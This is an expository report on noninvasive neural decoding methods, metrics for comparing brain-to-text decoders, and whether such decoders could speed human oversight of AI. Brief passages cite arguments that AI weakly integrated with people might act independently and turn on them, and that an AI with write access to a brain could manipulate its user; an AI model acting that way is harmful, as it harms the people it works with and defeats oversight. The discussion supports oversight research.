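# Forecasting noninvasive neural decoding and what it could add to human oversight of AI

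## Brain recording, AI oversight and why they have been linked

Noninvasive neural decoding means inferring what a person perceives, intends or judges using sensors outside the skull. The field relies mainly on four recording methods. Electroencephalography (EEG) measures the voltages that brain activity produces on the scalp, and magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the magnetic fields that the same activity produces. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) and functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) track changes in blood oxygen, fMRI with a large scanner and fNIRS with light shone through the scalp.

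Brain-computer interfaces turn such recordings into commands or text. Clinical research on them has concentrated on restoring movement and communication after stroke or paralysis. But since at least 2017, some technologists and AI safety researchers have argued that a better link between brains and computers would also help people keep AI systems under control. The best-known version of this argument depends on implants, while several later versions could start with sensors outside the head, which need no surgery.

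### What the four methods record

EEG and MEG signals both come mainly from currents in pyramidal neurons, a common type of cell in the brain's outer layer, the cortex. An EEG electrode picks up roughly the average activity of tens of millions of neurons beneath it, according to *Bio-robotics research for non-invasive myoelectric neural interfaces for upper-limb prosthetic control*. The current passes through brain tissue, fluid, skull and scalp, which all conduct electricity differently, and the voltage pattern spreads. Even a small active patch of cortex produces a wide pattern on the head, as Edgar, Wilson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Revolutionizing Pediatric Neurophysiology With Magnetoencephalography*. This spread makes the activity hard to locate but preserves its timing, which EEG can follow by the millisecond. Blinks and jaw movements also produce voltages, often larger than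 those from the brain.

Magnetic fields pass through the head with much less distortion, so the skull is a smaller problem for MEG, but the fields are tiny. According to *The dual future of OPM-MEG*, conventional MEG sensors work only at about −269 °C, inside an insulated vessel that holds them several centimetres from the scalp, and the whole apparatus stands in a heavy magnetically shielded room. Futurism put one such scanner's weight at about half a ton and its price at about $2 million. A newer sensor, the optically pumped magnetometer, needs no extreme cold and sits within millimetres of the scalp, where the fields are stronger. It is noisier than the cold sensors and still needs the shielded room.

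fMRI works because blood carrying oxygen and blood that has given it up behave differently in a magnetic field. The skull barely interferes and the images are detailed, but blood flow responds slowly to neural activity. *Brain-computer interface* (Jain, Raveendran and colleagues, 2026) gives the delay between the start of neural activity and the peak of the fMRI response as 3 to 6 seconds. Someone reading four words a second will read another 12 to 24 words before the response to the first one peaks, and the responses to all those words overlap.

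fNIRS has the same delay, plus a problem of depth. Light enters the scalp at one point, scatters along a banana-shaped path through the tissue and reaches a detector a short distance away, and the amount absorbed depends on the oxygen in the blood. Moving the detector further off lets the light probe deeper, but less of it arrives, as *Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) in medical research* explains. In practice the method covers only the cortex nearest the scalp. Published figures for its speed can mislead. Murray, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro‐XR Primer*, quote a resolution of 10 milliseconds in their text and put fNIRS in the "second range" in their comparison table. The short figure fits how often an instrument can take a reading. The blood sets the longer one, and a decoder has to live with it.

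The table combines values from Murray and colleagues, Jain and colleagues, Futurism, and *Functional Near-Infrared Spectroscopy in Schizophrenia Research* (Liang, Zhang and Liu, 2025). Costs vary a good deal with configuration.

| Method | Time resolution | Spatial resolution | Typical cost | Portable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | Milliseconds | Centimetres | $10,000–60,000 | Yes |
| MEG | Milliseconds | Millimetres with the newer sensors | About $2 million for a conventional scanner | No |
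| fMRI | Seconds | Millimetres or finer | High | No |
| fNIRS | Seconds | 1–3 cm, near the surface only | $10,000–60,000 | Yes |

No method in the table combines speed, detail and a price an ordinary office could afford. Jain and colleagues put the signal-to-noise ratio of implants at roughly 100 times that of scalp EEG, and electrodes inside the cortex can detect single neurons. Implants are therefore useful for judging what sensors outside the head miss.

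### How a decoder works

A decoder is a statistical model that infers something about a person from recordings of their brain activity. To build one that detects from EEG whether somebody has just noticed a mistake, researchers might first record volunteers as they watch a computer answer several hundred questions, some of them wrongly. They then label each stretch of the recording "error" or "correct". To train the decoder, they use software to filter out noise, reduce each stretch to a few informative features, such as the voltage over the front and middle of the scalp, and fit a model that separates the two labels. Finally, they test the model on recordings not used in training.

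This example is based on a known signal, the error-related potential. Jain and colleagues describe it as a negative voltage over the front and middle of the head that appears within 500 milliseconds of an incorrect action and is large enough to detect from a single occurrence.

How well a decoder works on new data depends on how much those data differ from its training data. Later trials from the same session are the easiest test, because the cap has not moved and the volunteer is in much the same state. A recording from another day is harder, and one from a person who was not in the training data is usually harder still. A reviewer who had to spend hours training a decoder every morning would gain little from it.

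Unspoken reactions are also hard to label. When volunteers type or repeat set sentences, researchers know which words they intended, but there is no such record for an unspoken reaction. In the example above, the label comes from the answer key, so if a volunteer overlooks a mistake, that stretch of the recording is still marked "error". Asking volunteers afterwards what they noticed helps, but the decoder then learns to predict reports they could have given without it.

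### What overseeing an AI system involves

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as deliberate activity aimed at reducing the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. They describe it as a loop in which overseers monitor the system, assess the risk, decide what to do and intervene. A radiologist completes the loop by reading an AI tool's report on a head scan, noticing a bleed that the tool missed and correcting the report. A developer who studies months of outputs and then retrains the model also completes it, but more slowly.

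Someone reviewing what an AI agent did overnight has to read a log of the commands it ran and the messages it sent, understand it, judge whether the behaviour was acceptable, and report that judgment so that a person or program can act on it. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which the overseer collects cues until the evidence warrants stepping in. Monitoring can fail in three ways before there is anything to report: the relevant cue never reaches the overseer, the overseer doesn't notice it, or the overseer notices it but misreads it.

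Oversight bandwidth is the amount of AI behaviour a person can check to a stated standard of accuracy in a given time. For example, if a reviewer checks 20 agent logs an hour, catches nine in ten of the serious faults and wrongly flags no more than one in twenty clean logs, their bandwidth is 20 logs an hour at that standard. The definition needs a standard because anyone could approve 500 logs an hour without reading them. Gaube and colleagues list one incentive to rush, productivity targets that reward rapid acceptance of AI output, among the pressures that undermine oversight.

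If the stages follow one another, the time for each item is

$$t = t_{\text{read}} + t_{\text{understand}} + t_{\text{judge}} + t_{\text{report}}$$

and the bandwidth is $1/t$. A perfect, instantaneous output channel would remove only the last term. For the same reason oversight bandwidth differs from information transfer rate, the usual engineering measure of how many bits per second a decoder conveys about a user's choice. A verdict of approve or reject carries at most one bit, whether the reviewer spent ten seconds on it or an hour.

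### The case for a faster connection

Elon Musk made the argument famous when he started the implant company Neuralink. Tim Urban's 2017 Wait But Why post *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future* sets it out, with long quotations from Musk. The argument starts from how slowly people output information, for example by typing on a phone with two thumbs. Musk reasoned that if people communicate that slowly, they will be only weakly integrated with AI and it will act independently of them. He thought that the more separate AI is, the more likely it is to turn on people. He proposed merging with AI through an electrode array that would act as a third layer of the brain, on top of the limbic system and the cortex.

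The weak point in the argument is the assumption that a faster connection makes AI safer. A fast connection lets a person tell a machine more, but it does not make the machine comply. Musk conceded to Urban that more bandwidth would not solve every problem, but defended it as "directionally correct".

Musk still held the view in August 2024, when Fortune (2024) reported that the company's long-term goal was closer AI-human symbiosis through high-volume communication. In the interview behind that report, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, Musk argued that people average less than one bit per second, because a day has 86,400 seconds and nobody communicates 86,400 tokens (words or pieces of words) in a day. This arithmetic is loose, since a token usually carries several bits. The average also includes sleep and silence, so it is a poor guide to how fast a reviewer at work can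 report a judgment. A better starting point is the estimate of about 10 bits per second by the Caltech neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, although the implant maker Paradromics questions it in *The Case for High-Data-Rate BCIs*.

All of Musk's plan needs implants, and the merger needs devices that write to the brain as well as read from it. MIT Technology Review was dismissive in 2017, complaining that Musk had not explained how to get from crude brain recordings to such a device. The same article included Facebook's promise of a noninvasive skullcap that would transmit sentences at 100 words per minute within two years. Nine years later, The Next Web's *Meta’s AI reads typed sentences from the brain, no surgery required* (2026) reports that the company, now Meta, has a noninvasive text decoder, Brain2Qwerty v2, but that it needs a room-sized scanner and cannot work in real time.

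### From merging to helping with alignment

In *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment* (2021), the pseudonymous writer niplav looked for a clear explanation of how merging with AI would make it safe and found none. (Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to act in line with what people want.) Most proposals for merging, niplav argued, amount to faster interaction. A person at a keyboard can already give feedback to a model or inspect its workings, so a brain-computer interface adds speed but no new kind of control. If the interface makes overseers twice as fast and the AI then becomes twice as fast too, the overseers lose the advantage they gained.

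That objection is strong against the hope that interfaces will let people keep up with ever more capable machines, but weaker against the modest aim of increasing oversight bandwidth by a constant factor. Doubling that bandwidth would be worth about as much as a second reviewer, and an organisation could compare the price of the equipment with that reviewer's salary. niplav also noted that an AI system with write access to someone's neurons might manipulate that person directly, a danger that read-only devices avoid.

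A November 2021 post on the forum LessWrong distinguished three ways in which interfaces might matter for AI, a distinction that niplav's essay also cites. Interfaces could enhance human intelligence, merge people with AI systems, or aid alignment by supplying more and better data about people. Enhancement and merging seemed to the author to require breakthroughs in implants. Aiding alignment requires only reading brain activity, and the author thought existing noninvasive equipment might be enough for it, but was unsure how much detail the recordings would need.

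The post sketched a few forms this aid could take. Developers could train a model to imitate a person's brain recordings along with their words, or try to infer what people value from neural data. The idea closest to oversight concerns the approval signal, the feedback a person gives when judging an AI's output. A brain recording might reveal more about the person's reaction than a yes or no. The author left open whether it would be much better than ratings from 1 to 10 or cheaper signals such as pupil size and heart rate, which are still the right comparisons five years later.

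### A workshop and a roadmap

In January 2023, 16 technical researchers and specialists spent two hours listing ways in which neurotechnology might help with alignment. *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* records six clusters of ideas:

- extracting human knowledge with brain-computer interfaces
- enhancing human abilities
- understanding how people form values
- "cyborgism", the interleaving of human and machine thinking
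- emulating whole brains in software
- using brain signals as a reward for training AI

Participants ranked the clusters and judged the ideas with the greatest expected impact to be the least feasible and the slowest to develop. They worried that the hardware might arrive after the AI it was meant to help with. These rankings are opinions from a short meeting, and the organisers did the cost ranking themselves because nobody joined that group.

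The participants observed that most of the clusters depend on measuring people during a task, which is easiest with whole-brain methods such as fMRI, and that present electrodes destroy too many neurons to scale up to a whole brain. They did not sort the clusters by whether they need surgery, but implants or something equally drastic look unavoidable for emulation and the bolder kinds of enhancement. A reward signal could be much cruder. One commenter on the write-up, who was attending a related workshop, suggested that a coarse reaction of disgust or fear, pooled over several people, might be more trustworthy than feedback from another AI model. The commenter thought that simple EEG, or even skin conductance from a watch, might suffice. Another commenter disagreed about the field as a whole and guessed that most of the interesting uses need very large numbers of precise connections. Both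 could be right, since detecting a coarse reaction is very different from sharing a train of thought.

Tom Burns's proposal comes closest to day-to-day oversight. Burns has a background in neuroscience and mathematics, was previously affiliated with the AI safety organisation Timaeus, and moved to Cornell University's SciAI Center in 2024, according to Foresight Institute's profile, *Tom Burns*. In the abstract of a talk, *Scoping Brain-Computer Interfaces for AI Safety*, Burns set out to examine whether interfaces could support real-time human oversight and faster intervention over a five-year horizon, and whether this would be technically and economically feasible. Foresight Institute lists a project with the same aims among its past grants, with a review and a roadmap as the intended outputs. Neither description specifies whether the interfaces would be implanted or noninvasive. Like Musk,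 but in milder terms, the institute argues that neurotechnology might bridge a growing cognitive gap between people and machines. Its call for proposals, *Neurotechnology for Safe AI Grant*, also invites work on using human neural signals to train and evaluate AI, either live or after the fact.

### Two routes to more oversight

Set aside the ideas that need surgery and those that would redesign the AI instead of helping someone check it, and two routes remain.

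One route is a faster explicit channel. An explicit channel is any deliberate way of expressing a judgment, such as speaking, typing, pressing a key or composing text with a decoder. A decoder used this way competes with keyboards and microphones, which are cheap, need no training sessions and already work well for most people. Even if it is faster than they are, it shortens only the reporting stage.

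The other is passive decoding, which reads a reviewer's reaction from brain signals without asking the reviewer to express it. The obvious candidate is an error-related potential that appears as the reviewer's eyes pass over a suspicious command. Passive decoding might save time, or it might raise accuracy at the same speed by catching doubts the reviewer felt but did not act on. It should be compared with the reviewer's own stated judgment, because a signal that only repeats that judgment adds nothing. The signal also can't help much with a fault the reviewer never perceived.

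Mistakes are also easier to catch when someone composes text with a decoder, because they can see a wrong word and fix it. If a passive decoder misreads a reviewer's unease, the reviewer may never find out, and may not be sure what the right reading would have been.

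## Choosing a measure of decoding progress

A forecast needs a measure that is comparable across studies, and raw accuracy is not, because it depends on how many words a decoder has to choose from. In 2021, Moses and colleagues reported an implant that identified single words with 47.1% accuracy as a paralysed person tried to say them. A decoder using MEG recordings of someone listening to stories and sentences reaches 25.8%. Both choose from 50 words. The fMRI decoder that Tang, LeBel and colleagues (2023) describe in *Semantic reconstruction of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings* gets about 6.7% of words right, but it chooses from 6,867. *A Common Measure of Communication for Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Jayalath, Ballyk and Parker Jones, 2026) collects these figures in an attempt to put such systems on one scale.

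Vocabulary size sets the chance level. Random guessing is right 2% of the time among 50 words and 25% of the time among four, so an accuracy of 25% is well above chance for the larger vocabulary but no better than guessing for the smaller. Word frequency also matters. A decoder that always answered "the" would often be right, since "the" is so common in English. Many MEG studies therefore report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each word, so that always answering "the" scores no better than guessing.

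The tasks also differ. The person with the implant was trying to speak, while the other two decoders worked on language that people heard, and a listener isn't choosing what to say. Even within MEG and EEG, results depend on the recording device and the task. *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings* (d'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues, 2025) applied one method to recordings from 723 people and found MEG easier to decode than EEG, and reading easier than listening.

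Finally, some decoders use information that a person silently composing a message could not supply. In listening experiments, the audio file shows exactly when each word began, and researchers often cut the brain recording at those points. Jayalath and Parker Jones (2026), in *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text*, also give their decoder the number of words in each sentence.

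### Word and character error rates

When a decoder produces whole sentences, researchers usually report a word error rate (WER). They line up the output with the true text, count the words the decoder substituted (S), deleted (D) and inserted (I), and divide by the number of words in the true text (N):

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Suppose a reviewer wants to say "do not delete the backup files" and the decoder produces "do delete the backup file". It has dropped one word and got another wrong, so the WER is 2/6, or 33%. The character error rate (CER) is the same calculation on characters. The true sentence has 30 characters, counting spaces. The decoder dropped five of them: the word "not", the space after it, and the "s" in "files". The CER is therefore 5/30, or 17%. The missing "s" counts as a whole wrong word in the WER but as only one wrong character in the CER.

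Neither rate gives more weight to the words that matter most to the meaning. Losing "not" reversed the instruction but counted as an error in only one word out of six. If the decoder had produced "keep the saved copies", the reviewer's meaning would have survived, but the WER would have been 83%, with three wrong words and two missing ones.

Real output has the same problem. In the story that Tang and colleagues used as a test, the narrator says "i don't have my driver's license yet", and the decoder for one participant produced "she has not even started to learn to drive yet". That is a fair paraphrase apart from the change of person. But only the word "yet" matches, so there are six substitutions and three insertions against seven true words, a WER of 129%.

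Word error rate (WER) exceeds 100% when the errors outnumber the true words, and a decoder that outputs nothing scores exactly 100%. *Brain-to-Language Decoding*, a survey by Yang, Duan and colleagues (2026), includes results for three decoders that generate text from the EEG of people reading. When they have to write without being shown the correct preceding words, all three score above 108%, which is worse than outputting nothing.

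The driving licence line is one of the better decoded lines. Earlier in the same story, when the narrator is enjoying a quiet neighbourhood at night, another participant's decoder produced text about somebody who "plays guitar and video games for hours at a time". The WER is very high for both, so it can't distinguish the driving licence paraphrase from this miss.

### Similarity scores

Similarity scores are meant to measure how closely the decoded text matches the true text. The simplest, such as BLEU-1, count the individual words the two texts share. Others, such as BERTScore, use a language model to turn both texts into vectors (long lists of numbers that represent meaning) and measure how close the vectors are.

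A raw BERTScore is hard to interpret. Two unrelated English sentences still share common words and ordinary grammar, so they don't score zero. Antonello, Sarma and colleagues (2024) call the values "somewhat arbitrary" in *How Many Bytes Can You Take Out Of Brain-To-Text Decoding?* They had the language model write text with no brain data, scored that text too, and reported how many standard deviations above it the real output came. *Multilingual Brain Decoding Reveals Shared Cortical Semantic Geometry* (2026) uses a similar baseline. For each test text, the decoder's search procedure ran 200 times with random numbers in place of the scores it would normally derive from the brain, and the standardised score is

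$$Z = \frac{\text{sim} - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where sim is the similarity of the real output to the true text, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation for the 200 random outputs.

A Z-score is much better than a raw score, but it only tests whether a decoder does better than random output. If random outputs averaged 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.01, a decoder that reached 0.83 would have a Z of 3. That would be good evidence that the recording contributed something, but the text would be only slightly closer to the truth than random output, so the result would be no evidence that anyone could use it.

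Similarity scores also miss some of the errors that would worry an overseer most. Yang and colleagues warn that a score based on meaning can stay high when a name or a negation has changed. If a decoder turns the reviewer's "Do not delete the backup file" into "Do delete the backup file", the instruction is reversed, but the topic and most of the words are still right.

Word overlap can even rank decoders in the wrong order. Yang and colleagues compare three systems that generate text from the EEG of people reading sentences absent from the training data. The oldest, EEG-to-Text, has the most word overlap, with a BLEU-1 score of 11.9 out of 100, against 9.0 for SemKey and 7.8 for GLIM. A second test measured how often the generated text was closer to the right sentence than to any of 23 others. EEG-to-Text scored 4.17%, the rate expected from guessing, while GLIM reached 10.7% and SemKey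 16.2%.

### Retrieval accuracy

That second test measures retrieval accuracy, which is how often a decoder picks the correct item from a list of candidates. Much of the MEG work on single words uses it. A neural network turns each stretch of recording into a vector, and a program ranks the candidate words by how close their vectors are to that vector.

The list of candidate words always contains the right answer, which already makes the test much easier. Researchers can make it easier still by counting a success whenever the true word is among the ten highest-ranked candidates. Random guessing then succeeds 20% of the time with 50 candidates and 4% with 250. A person using such a decoder would still have to pick the word they meant out of ten, for every word in the sentence.

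*Temporal shortcuts confound non-invasive auditory language decoding and motivate shortcut-free evaluation* (2026) shows that models can reach top-10 accuracies that suggest a working decoder without using any brain data. Given only the duration of each word, two recent models averaged 60.9% on the 50-word task and 29.8% on the 250-word task.

### Wolpaw's formula for information per choice

Information theory can combine vocabulary and accuracy in one figure. If a person picks one of V options, all equally likely, an observer starts with log₂V bits of uncertainty about the choice. The decoder's output removes some of it, and the decoder's errors leave the rest. Subtracting what remains gives the formula that Jonathan Wolpaw and colleagues popularised in 1998, where P is the accuracy:

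$$B = \log_2 V + P\log_2 P + (1-P)\log_2\frac{1-P}{V-1}$$

B is the information in each choice. Dividing it by the time per choice gives the information transfer rate.

*Symbiotic brain-machine drawing via visual brain-computer interfaces* describes an interface with ten targets and four seconds per selection. Without errors, each selection carries log₂10, or 3.32 bits, for a rate of 0.83 bits per second. At 90% accuracy, each selection carries 3.32 − 0.14 − 0.65 ≈ 2.54 bits, or 0.63 bits per second. One wrong selection in ten removes almost a quarter of the information because nobody knows which selection was wrong. A choice between approve and reject carries only 0.53 bits at 90% accuracy.

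How time is counted matters as much as accuracy. A P300 speller flashes the rows and columns of a grid of letters and identifies the user's letter from the brain's response to the flashes. *Near-optimal P300 speller performance using large language models* uses the average time per selection, including every pause and correction. Counting only the flashing time would make the device appear faster than it is in use.

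Wolpaw's formula assumes that every option is equally likely, that the decoder is equally accurate on all of them, and that its mistakes are spread evenly over the remaining options. Without these assumptions, a researcher with a 50-word decoder would have to estimate 2,500 rates, one for each pairing of intended and decoded word. But *Performance assessment in brain-computer interface-based augmentative and alternative communication* warns that the formula can give unexpected results when the assumptions fail. People often use it for spellers in which they do fail, because mistakes cluster on the rows and columns next to the correct one. *Prediction of Auditory and Visual P300 Brain-Computer Interface Aptitude* rejects the formula for that reason and calculates the information from the actual mistakes of 40 participants.

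The formula also gives misleading values when accuracy is below chance. A four-option decoder that is always wrong scores 0.42 bits per choice. This is mathematically correct, since an answer known to be wrong rules out one option, but it is no use to a person trying to communicate. *Effect of Distracting Background Speech in an Auditory Brain–Computer Interface* sets the rate to zero when accuracy is 25% or lower.

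Language badly violates the first assumption, because a few words make up most of English usage. The formula also doesn't account for words a user wants that aren't in the decoder's vocabulary.

### Open-vocabulary mutual information

Jayalath, Ballyk and Parker Jones account for words the decoder does not support. They use a large body of text to estimate a reference distribution, which gives the probability that a user will want each word. If the decoder supports a set of words S, its lexical coverage, C, is the probability that the next word the user wants is in S.

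Now suppose that a user who wants an unsupported word makes no attempt, and the decoder stays silent. The output then reveals whether the word was in the vocabulary and, if it was, something about which word it was. With X for the intended word and Y for the output, the total information splits accordingly:

$$I(X;Y) = H_2(C) + C \cdot I(X;Y \mid X \in S)$$

H₂(C) is the information gained from learning whether the word was supported. When it wasn't, the output is always blank and provides no further information. When it was, which happens with probability C, the output also carries whatever information the decoder conveys within its vocabulary. Jayalath and colleagues discard H₂(C) because it doesn't help identify which supported word the user meant, and they call the remaining product open-vocabulary mutual information (OVMI).

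In the paper's toy case, a user might want any of 1,000 equally likely words. System A supports 50 of them (5% coverage) and never makes a mistake, so it conveys 0.05 × log₂50 = 0.28 bits per intended word. System B supports all 1,000 (100% coverage) and is right half the time, so Wolpaw's formula gives 9.97 − 0.50 − 5.48 = 3.98 bits. System A is more accurate, but System B's OVMI is fourteen times as high. The example also shows why the discarded term had to be left out. It comes to 0.29 bits for System A, so including it would have doubled the score of a system that outputs nothing for 95% of intended words.

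### How existing systems compare

For real decoders, Jayalath and colleagues based their main reference distribution on British film and television subtitles, to represent broad spoken English. A word drawn from this distribution carries 9.77 bits on average, and they express each system's OVMI as a share of that average. The table includes two more implants that decode attempted speech, from Willett and colleagues in 2023 and Card and colleagues in 2024. The three MEG rows are named after public datasets of people listening to speech. The first two use the decoder of d'Ascoli and colleagues, and the third uses a newer model, MEG-XL.

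| System | Vocabulary | Words correct | Share of information in broad spoken English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card, implant | 125,000 | 97.5% | 93.7% |
| Willett, implant | 125,000 | 76.2% | 72.0% |
| Willett, implant, single words | 50 | 94.0% | 6.7% |
| Tang, fMRI | 6,867 | 6.7% | 3.6% |
| Moses, implant, single words | 50 | 47.1% | 2.4% |
| LibriBrain100, MEG | 50 | 25.8% | 2.4% |
| Armeni, MEG | 50 | 20.8% | 1.8% |
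| MEG-MASC, MEG | 50 | 8.5% | 0.3% |

The two Willett rows show how much coverage matters. Moving from 50 words to 125,000 lowered accuracy from 94.0% to 76.2% but raised the share of information more than tenfold. But Jayalath and colleagues find that errors limit noninvasive decoders more than vocabulary does, probably because the signal is weaker outside the skull. Adding words will not help a decoder that misidentifies three out of four words in a 50-word vocabulary. Any improvement in noninvasive decoding should therefore appear first as better accuracy on small vocabularies.

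The fMRI decoder has the lowest accuracy in the table but the highest noninvasive score, and that score may be too high. Tang's study reports a WER rather than per-word accuracy, so Jayalath and colleagues set P to 1 − WER. This is a cautious estimate of the share of words decoded correctly, since inserted words raise the WER without making any correct word wrong. However, the calculation also assumes that the decoder is equally accurate on all 6,867 words. If most of its matches were words like "i" and "the", which a language model would often guess correctly by chance, the true information would be lower than 3.6%.

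The first two MEG figures are in doubt for another reason. Jayalath and Parker Jones found that the same kind of decoder scores almost as well on synthetic signals (22.0%) as on real ones (22.3%), because word timing leaks into its input.

The ranking also depends on what the user wants to say. The 50-word Willett system rises from 6.7% to 42.3% when measured against a list of 36 core words for people who use communication aids. The single-word Moses system and the LibriBrain100 MEG decoder tie on broad spoken English, but Moses leads by 16.5% to 7.3% on the communication-aid list, and LibriBrain100 leads by 2.6% to 1.0% on a Sherlock Holmes story. Nobody has published a reference distribution for people who review AI logs. If a reviewer only reported "approve", "reject" or "escalate", those three words would give complete coverage, and subtitles would be the wrong reference.

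OVMI has limits that a better reference distribution would not remove. It scores each word separately, although context makes many words in a sentence easy to guess. A decoder with a good language-model prior (an estimate of which word sequences are likely before seeing any brain data) therefore gets full credit for words the model could have guessed alone. For example, the Moses system scores 2.4% on single words and 4.7% on sentences, where a language model helps. OVMI also gives no credit for paraphrase, so the line about learning to drive scores close to zero.

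A good score on heard speech also doesn't show that anyone could communicate with the device, as Jayalath and colleagues say. OVMI is measured per word, so multiplying it by words per minute should give a rate, but in a listening experiment that rate would reflect the narrator's pace.

### What to record for each result

OVMI is the best single scale available for comparing speech decoders across studies, but a forecaster can't rely on it alone. Jayalath and Parker Jones report a WER of 36.6% for MEG after removing the timing leak, which seems close to an implant's, but their decoder had a vocabulary of 92 words and worked on a dataset with about 80 hours of recordings from one listener. It also knew when each word began and combined five separate recordings of every word. With one recording per word, the WER was 65.6%.

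At a minimum, a forecaster should write down six things beside every score:

- **Task.** Whether the person was listening, reading, imagining speech or trying to produce it, and whether they chose the words.
- **Vocabulary.** How many words or candidates the decoder chose from, and therefore what guessing would score.
- **Speed.** Words or selections per minute, with pauses, corrections and repeated recordings counted. Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues (2026), in *From Neurons to Conversation*, also want studies to report the delay before the output appears.
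- **Hours of training data.** How much came from the user and how much from other people, and how often the user has to provide more. In the 2023 Willett study, collecting new data took 41 minutes a day on average, and the whole daily preparation took 140, according to Yang and colleagues.
- **Timing.** Whether the decoder was told when words began or how many there were.
- **Language-model-only baseline.** What the same system scores with no brain data. *The Semantic Bottleneck* (2026) points out that a text score alone can't show whether a sentence came from the brain or from the language model that wrote it. Only the improvement over this baseline could have come from the recording.

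## Assessing what fMRI and fNIRS can decode

The fMRI decoder that Tang and colleagues built does semantic reconstruction, which means generating text that matches the meaning of what a person heard, saw or imagined, but not necessarily the words. It makes more than nine errors for every ten words, yet it can render a remark about not having a driver's license as one about not having started to learn to drive. Recovering the meaning might be enough for oversight. If a reviewer thinks "this agent had no business touching the backups", the decoder doesn't need to reproduce those words, as long as it conveys the objection accurately and soon enough for someone to act on it.

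### How the decoder turns a scan into text

Three people each listened to 16 hours of spoken stories in an fMRI scanner, and the researchers made a separate decoder for each person, according to NIH's *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words*. Yang and colleagues report that the scanner produced one image every two seconds, and that each image was made up of cubes called voxels, 2.6 millimetres on a side.

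The decoder starts with an encoding model, which works in the opposite direction and predicts the scan from the text. A GPT language model turns the words of the stories into lists of numbers, called features, and linear regression finds the weights that best predict each voxel's activity from those features. Blood responds late, so models of this kind usually have separate weights for several delays:

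$$\hat{r}_v(t) = \sum_d w_{v,d} \cdot x(t-d)$$

The left side is the predicted activity of voxel v at time t. On the right, x(t − d) holds the features of the words heard d seconds earlier, and w holds the weights for that voxel and delay. After training on enough stories, the model can predict the scan for a sentence the person has never heard.

To decode a new scan, the researchers look for the text whose predicted scan fits it best. They can't try every possible sentence, so a language model generates likely next words, and a procedure called beam search keeps only the best few candidates at each step. Suppose the search currently holds two candidates, "he walked to the" and "she drove to the". The language model generates "station" and "shop" as next words for each, making four candidates. The encoding model predicts a scan for each one, and the search keeps the two that best fit the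 real scan. If both are about driving, the search can't return to the walking candidates, even if a later scan would have fit them better.

This search recovers the gist better than the wording. A language model gives "station" and "airport" similar features, so the encoding model predicts similar scans for them, and noise in the recording hides the difference.

### How much comes through

The word error rate for the three participants was 92% to 94%, but similarity scores look better. In *Semantic decoding across participants and stimulus modalities*, Tang and Huth (2024) found that the similarity between decoded and true text was 15.3 standard deviations above chance for decoders trained on ten hours of a person's own data.

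Raw scores give a better idea of the size of the gain. In *Decoding Continuous Character-based Language from Non-invasive Brain Recordings*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) applied a similar search to Chinese, one character at a time, with 20 people who each listened for 2.7 hours. As a baseline, they also scored text from a language model whose only input from the scans was an estimate of the text's length. For the six participants in their main comparison, word and character overlap (BLEU) averaged 0.22 for the decoder and 0.17 for the baseline. SBERT, a score for sentence meaning, averaged 0.40 for the decoder and 0.28 for the baseline.

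One of their test passages describes a boy who is the tallest in his class but feels smaller than everyone else, and whose poverty has made him proud. In English translation, the decoded text says that "his family was extremely poor, which sometimes made him quite sad". The decoder captured the poverty and the unhappiness but replaced the boy's height with a remark about his looks. The researchers picked this example by hand to show typical behaviour. A colleague reading a reviewer's message decoded this accurately would learn that something was wrong with the backups, but perhaps not what was wrong or which backups were affected.

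Tang and colleagues also tested their decoders, trained only on listening, while participants imagined telling stories and while they watched silent videos. Imagined storytelling is the closest of these tests to composing a message. For that test, the researchers compared the decoded text with separately recorded accounts of what participants had imagined. The videos had no words, so any match had to come from what Tang and Huth describe as representations of meaning shared by vision and language.

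Ramakrishnan (2023) reports in *A 'brain decoder' can read minds. But how good is it?* that the decoder produced gibberish when participants resisted. The neuroscientist Edmund Lalor, who was not involved in the research, told Ramakrishnan that the threat to privacy was minimal. Tang and Huth conclude that participants have to cooperate during both the training and the use of the decoder. That is reassuring about covert mind-reading, but it complicates passive monitoring. If deliberately thinking about something else defeats the decoder, a tired reviewer's drifting attention might defeat it too.

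### Borrowing data from other people

Sixteen hours in a scanner is a lot to ask of every user, so Tang and Huth tried to collect most of the training data from other people. They recorded brain activity from three participants during ten hours of stories each, then decoded each person's activity with decoders trained on the other two. To use one person's decoder on another, they played everyone the same material and trained a converter, a linear model that predicts one person's voxel activity from another's.

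With 70 minutes of shared stories, the converted scans produced text that scored 9.2 standard deviations above chance. With 70 minutes of silent film, the score was 8.3, even though the test was still a spoken story. Both scores are more than half the 15.3 reached by a decoder trained on ten hours of the person's own data, and both methods beat a decoder trained only on the same small amount of the new person's data. However, the study included only three people, and the decoded text was less precise and less consistent than text from their own decoders.

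Other groups find that data from several people can help. Zhang and colleagues trained decoders on some participants and applied them to others. The average SBERT score was 0.41, about the same as for personal decoders. In *A Pre-trained Framework for Multilingual Brain Decoding Using Non-invasive Recordings*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2025) removed 60% of each person's training data, and similarity scores for English fell to 89% of their former level. Adding recordings from other English listeners raised them to 97%.

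*Optimizing fMRI Data Acquisition for Decoding Natural Speech with Limited Participants* (2025) used 13.5 hours of recordings from each of eight people and found that collecting more data per person improves decoding more than adding people. This is compatible with the previous finding. Other people's data are a good substitute when a new user has provided only an hour, but the best possible decoder still requires that user to spend many hours in the scanner.

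Tang and Huth note that somebody who consents to watch silent films in a scanner may not realise that the recordings could help to decode language from their brain.

### Newer text decoders

Later decoders score higher, but the improvement depends on the measure. *Language Reconstruction with Brain Predictive Coding from fMRI Data* (Yin, Ye and Li, 2024; published at the computational linguistics conference ACL in 2026) describes a decoder without an encoding model. Its main network generates text directly from ten consecutive images, or 20 seconds of scanning. A second network extracts information from brain areas that seem to help predict upcoming words and passes it to the first.

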